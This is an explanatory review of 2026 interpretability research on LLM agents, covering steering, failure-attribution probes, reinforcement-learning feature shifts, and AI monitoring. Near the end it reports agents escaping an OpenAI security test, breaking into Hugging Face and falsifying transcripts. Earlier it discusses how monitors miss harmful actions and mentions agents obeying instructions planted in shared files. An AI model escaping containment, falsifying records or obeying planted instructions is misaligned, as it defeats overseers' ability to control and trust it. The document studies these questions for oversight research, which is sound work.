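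An action counts as fixed if it is on the list, even if it does nothing for the task. A user could more simply have a program compare each action with the list, catch every hallucination of this kind and ask the model to try again. Steering would have to beat this to be useful in practice, and Orgad and colleagues wanted interpretability researchers to make this kind of comparison. The study's value is in what it shows about the methods, since most of an agent's mistakes can't be checked against such a list.

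### No small group of components

Researchers who look for circuits usually assume that a few components produce the behaviour. Earlier work had attributed made-up facts to MLPs overpowering the attention heads, so Aghzal and colleagues strengthened heads and weakened MLPs in about 40 combinations. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLPs. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Tripling the output of the heads in layers 22 and 27 broke 27.6% of the valid actions.

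Changing one component could cause errors unlike those the model made on its own. When the researchers multiplied the output of the MLP in layer 15 by ten, the model replaced a valid name with a meaningless code full of zeros. Its natural mistakes looked like real page elements, such as a box for searching by make or model. Someone who only counted errors might have taken this MLP for the source of the hallucinations.

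Steering along a single direction could therefore correct most of the mistakes, even though no small group of components seemed to cause them. Many components may each contribute a little to that direction, and steering changes the total without showing which components contributed.

Adding noise to the list of actions in the prompt made the model much less likely to write "Search", while adding noise to the task description had little effect. So the list matters, but researchers still don't know which of its properties leads to the mistake. They have no obvious swap to try, unlike with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, where they could replace one name with the other and see the answer change.

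In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy its name from the record of its earlier steps. In those steps, noise in the list did not affect its choice. Backup heads cause the same problem, but here the backup is text the agent wrote itself.

### Two runs that stop matching

Activation patching requires two runs that differ in one known way. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the agent. The invented example below shows what can happen next.

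| Step | Original run | Run without "Shop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicks "Shop" | Clicks "Financing" |
| 2 | Sees a list of makes and clicks "Tesla" | Sees a loan form and enters a price |
| 3 | Sees a list of Teslas and clicks "Model 3" | Sees monthly payments and tries to click "Search", which does not exist |

At step 1, the two prompts differ by one line, so patching can still show how the missing line affects the choice. By step 3, the page, the list of actions and the record of earlier steps are all different. If a researcher copies activations from step 3 of the original run into the other run, the patch changes all of these at once. It may make the agent click "Model 3", but the page of monthly payments has no such link. The agent would have replaced one hallucination with another, although in a normal patching experiment this would count as restoring the right answer.

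In the real experiment, removing the chosen action produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action 28.1% of the time, and their pages had about half their words in common. The pages became somewhat more alike over the following two steps, perhaps because pages on one site share menus, but the actions still matched less than 30% of the time. Live websites can change between visits, so some of the difference might have appeared even if no action had been removed.

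Aghzal and colleagues are among the few mechanistic researchers to draw on the literature on explaining sequential decisions. They cite work by Tsirtsis and colleagues on finding how a series of decisions could have gone differently, but point out that it assumes a known set of states and comparable trajectories, and the open web provides neither. They cite no work on policy summaries.

They also tried a 131,072-feature sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained for this model. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the mistake. This is probably because the autoencoder had learned from ordinary text, which contains few examples of an agent keeping track of a goal or choosing a tool. But they tested only one autoencoder at one layer, and the obvious next experiment is to train one on agents' traces.

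### Finding the step where a run went wrong

The web agent's mistakes are visible as soon as it makes them, but in a longer run someone first has to find the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model that reads a failed transcript contains more information about the faulty step than appears in its answer.

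They used a benchmark called Who&When, whose transcripts come from groups of cooperating agents. Each transcript has a label for the earliest mistake that led to the failure. One set of transcripts averages nine steps and the other 29. The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the transcript, and the researchers save its activations at the last token of each step.
2. They train a probe to tell faulty steps from the rest, using labelled transcripts.
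3. On a new transcript, the probe scores every step, and the step with the highest score is its answer.

The researchers also tried to improve the model's own answers with a method they call grafting. They found attention heads that tend to focus on the faulty step, and other heads that strongly influence which step number the model writes. If most heads in the first group focus on step 4 of a new transcript, the researchers adjust the second group to make the answer "4" more likely.

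The table shows how often each method found the exact step. The experiment used seven small models, and the first three rows are for the largest, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen2.5-7B, best of three prompts | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Grafting | 30.2% | 10.7% |
| Probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Asking the best large model | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

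Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probe and the model's answers a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The comparison favours the probe, however, because it learned from labelled failures and the prompted model did not. If mistakes tend to occur early, or if one type of agent makes most of them, a probe could succeed by learning this pattern. The heads used for grafting also came from labelled examples, so a head that always focuses on early steps might do well. A probe given only each step's number and the agent's name would show how much of the gap such patterns explain.

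The test sets were also small, with 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones. For the long transcripts, the percentages mean that the probe found eight faulty steps and the best prompt found two.

An overseer with access to a leading model would have done better by asking it than by probing a small one. It is not yet known whether probing the leading model would do better still. These activations come from a model that read the transcript afterwards, so they may help to locate a mistake, but they don't record what the agents computed when they made it.

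### What reinforcement learning changes

Both of these studies examined finished models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues followed a language model through reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that produced the Atari agents, to find out whether the training gives a model new features or makes it use existing ones more.

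Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this purpose, because each one numbers its features arbitrarily. Feature 12 before training has no connection to feature 12 in an autoencoder trained on the finished model. Du and colleagues therefore pooled the activations of the original model and all its saved versions, trained one autoencoder on the whole collection, and then kept it fixed. This lets them measure how far each feature f moves:

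Δ_f = (average activation after training) − (average activation before training)

Their main experiment used 13 versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, from the start of training to step 600. The model earned a reward only if its answer to a mathematics problem was correct and appeared inside a required marker. About ten of the 12,288 features accounted for most of the change in layer 27, near the output, and the largest change there was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, while those that grew weaker responded more to the content of the problems, such as objects and units.

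Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The model's score more than tripled mainly because it learned to present its answers properly. Adding the features had about the same effect as training. The paper's abstract says the features recovered about 80% of the gain, which is lower than these figures suggest. Each percentage comes from about 120 problems, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little.

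A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. Training had made successful answers more likely, but the model could already produce them.

Another 2,000 training steps also improved the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its accuracy on one test from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement. These features stay active throughout the trained model's answer, whereas they fade in the original model.

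This is a direct application of mechanistic methods to reinforcement learning, but the model only answered questions. It used no tools, and its actions did not change the problem. Training an agent on long tasks might change other things, such as how it recovers from errors. The experiments that removed features gave clear results only for the smallest of the three model sizes. Still, the method could help an overseer compare an agent before and after training, since a score alone would have suggested that this model had become three times as good at mathematics.

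### The laboratories change course

Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress with experiments. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Among the studies that had influenced him, he named Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested.

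A year later Anthropic described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while translating activations into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production.

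One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is that people investigating incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

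The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They could still be useful as a second line if they fail in different cases from a monitor that reads text. Suppose the text monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and the internal monitor misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10% of harmful actions will get past both. If the internal monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, adding it gains nothing. An internal monitor's error rate on the cases other monitors miss is therefore more informative than its overall error rate.

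Anthropic's Jacobian lens turns a model's activations into words. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the words the model may produce later, averaged over many positions in many texts. (Zahavy and colleagues' saliency maps for Atari agents used the same kind of calculation, but on pixels.) Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations and gave little or no weight to groups that produced poor readings. In their tests, the new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they asked readers to treat this as an early result. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for interpretability tools, has released the new lens and another tool developed with Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder.

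A tool that reads activations can at least give different answers for the two delivery robots, which the system that generated spoken-style reasons for a Frogger agent's moves could not do. But fluent text can also make a wrong reading convincing, so researchers need to check the reading by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the text implies.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that in 2026 OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had helped write both *Zoom In* and the CoinRun study. Transluce is taking another approach by training specialized models to answer questions about how other models behave.

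### What activations leave out

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds prompts, runs tools and stores state. Only the model has weights and activations. The book's chapter on mechanistic interpretability for agents covers induction heads, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, all of which come from research on the model alone.

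The web agent shows why the harness matters. A program created the agent's list of possible actions from the page. If the program missed a real search box, the agent's attempt to use the box would count as a hallucination, even though a person looking at the page would see nothing wrong. Comparing the list with the page could reveal this fault, but no analysis of activations could. Similarly, if a program cuts an important instruction from the agent's history, the activations may show that the model is not using the instruction, but not that the program removed it.

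When several agents interact, explaining what one of them does may require information from outside the models. If one agent follows a harmful instruction that another left in a shared file, its activations may show how it responded to the text but not who wrote it.

Long histories create the opposite problem, which is too much evidence. Researchers who keep only one vector per token in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B still get about 10 billion numbers from a trace of 100,000 tokens. They have to decide which moments to examine, like the person watching a game-playing agent.

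Many overseers also have no access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

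Henry argues that the investigators needed to see inside the model, and notes that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". A record of activations might have been harder to falsify, but so would a copy of the transcripts stored out of the agents' reach. OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident therefore supports running that simpler monitor at least as strongly as it supports looking inside the model. Henry acknowledges that tools for reading a model's internals in such a case are still at an early stage.

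### Combining levels of explanation

Aghzal and colleagues proposed combining the study of an agent's behaviour with mechanistic interpretability in an earlier 2026 paper, *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution*. A failure can develop over many steps and involve several parts of the agent, so they want to trace it at more than one level. Their study of the web agent covers only the mechanistic level.

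For the failed search for a Tesla, an investigation along these lines might go as follows:

1. Use the trace to find the step where the run first went wrong.
2. Check whether the list of actions, the tools and the memory were correct at that step.
3. Remove or change parts of the prompt to see which of them affect the choice.
4. If the prompt was correct, use probes and patching at that step to study how the model turned it into a nonexistent search box.

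In this order, every experiment in the last two stages starts from the same saved prompt, so the investigator does not have to compare whole runs that have diverged. The investigator also examines activations only after ruling out faults that activations cannot reveal.

The weakest stage is the first, identifying the step that caused the failure. On Who&When's long transcripts, even the best model that Zheng and colleagues tested chose the wrong step about 60% of the time. A careful analysis of that step could then accurately explain something that did not cause the failure. Aghzal and colleagues want benchmarks that provide an environment, a set of runs and the true cause of each failure, so that researchers can test the whole process. They know of no such benchmark for mechanistic work on agents.
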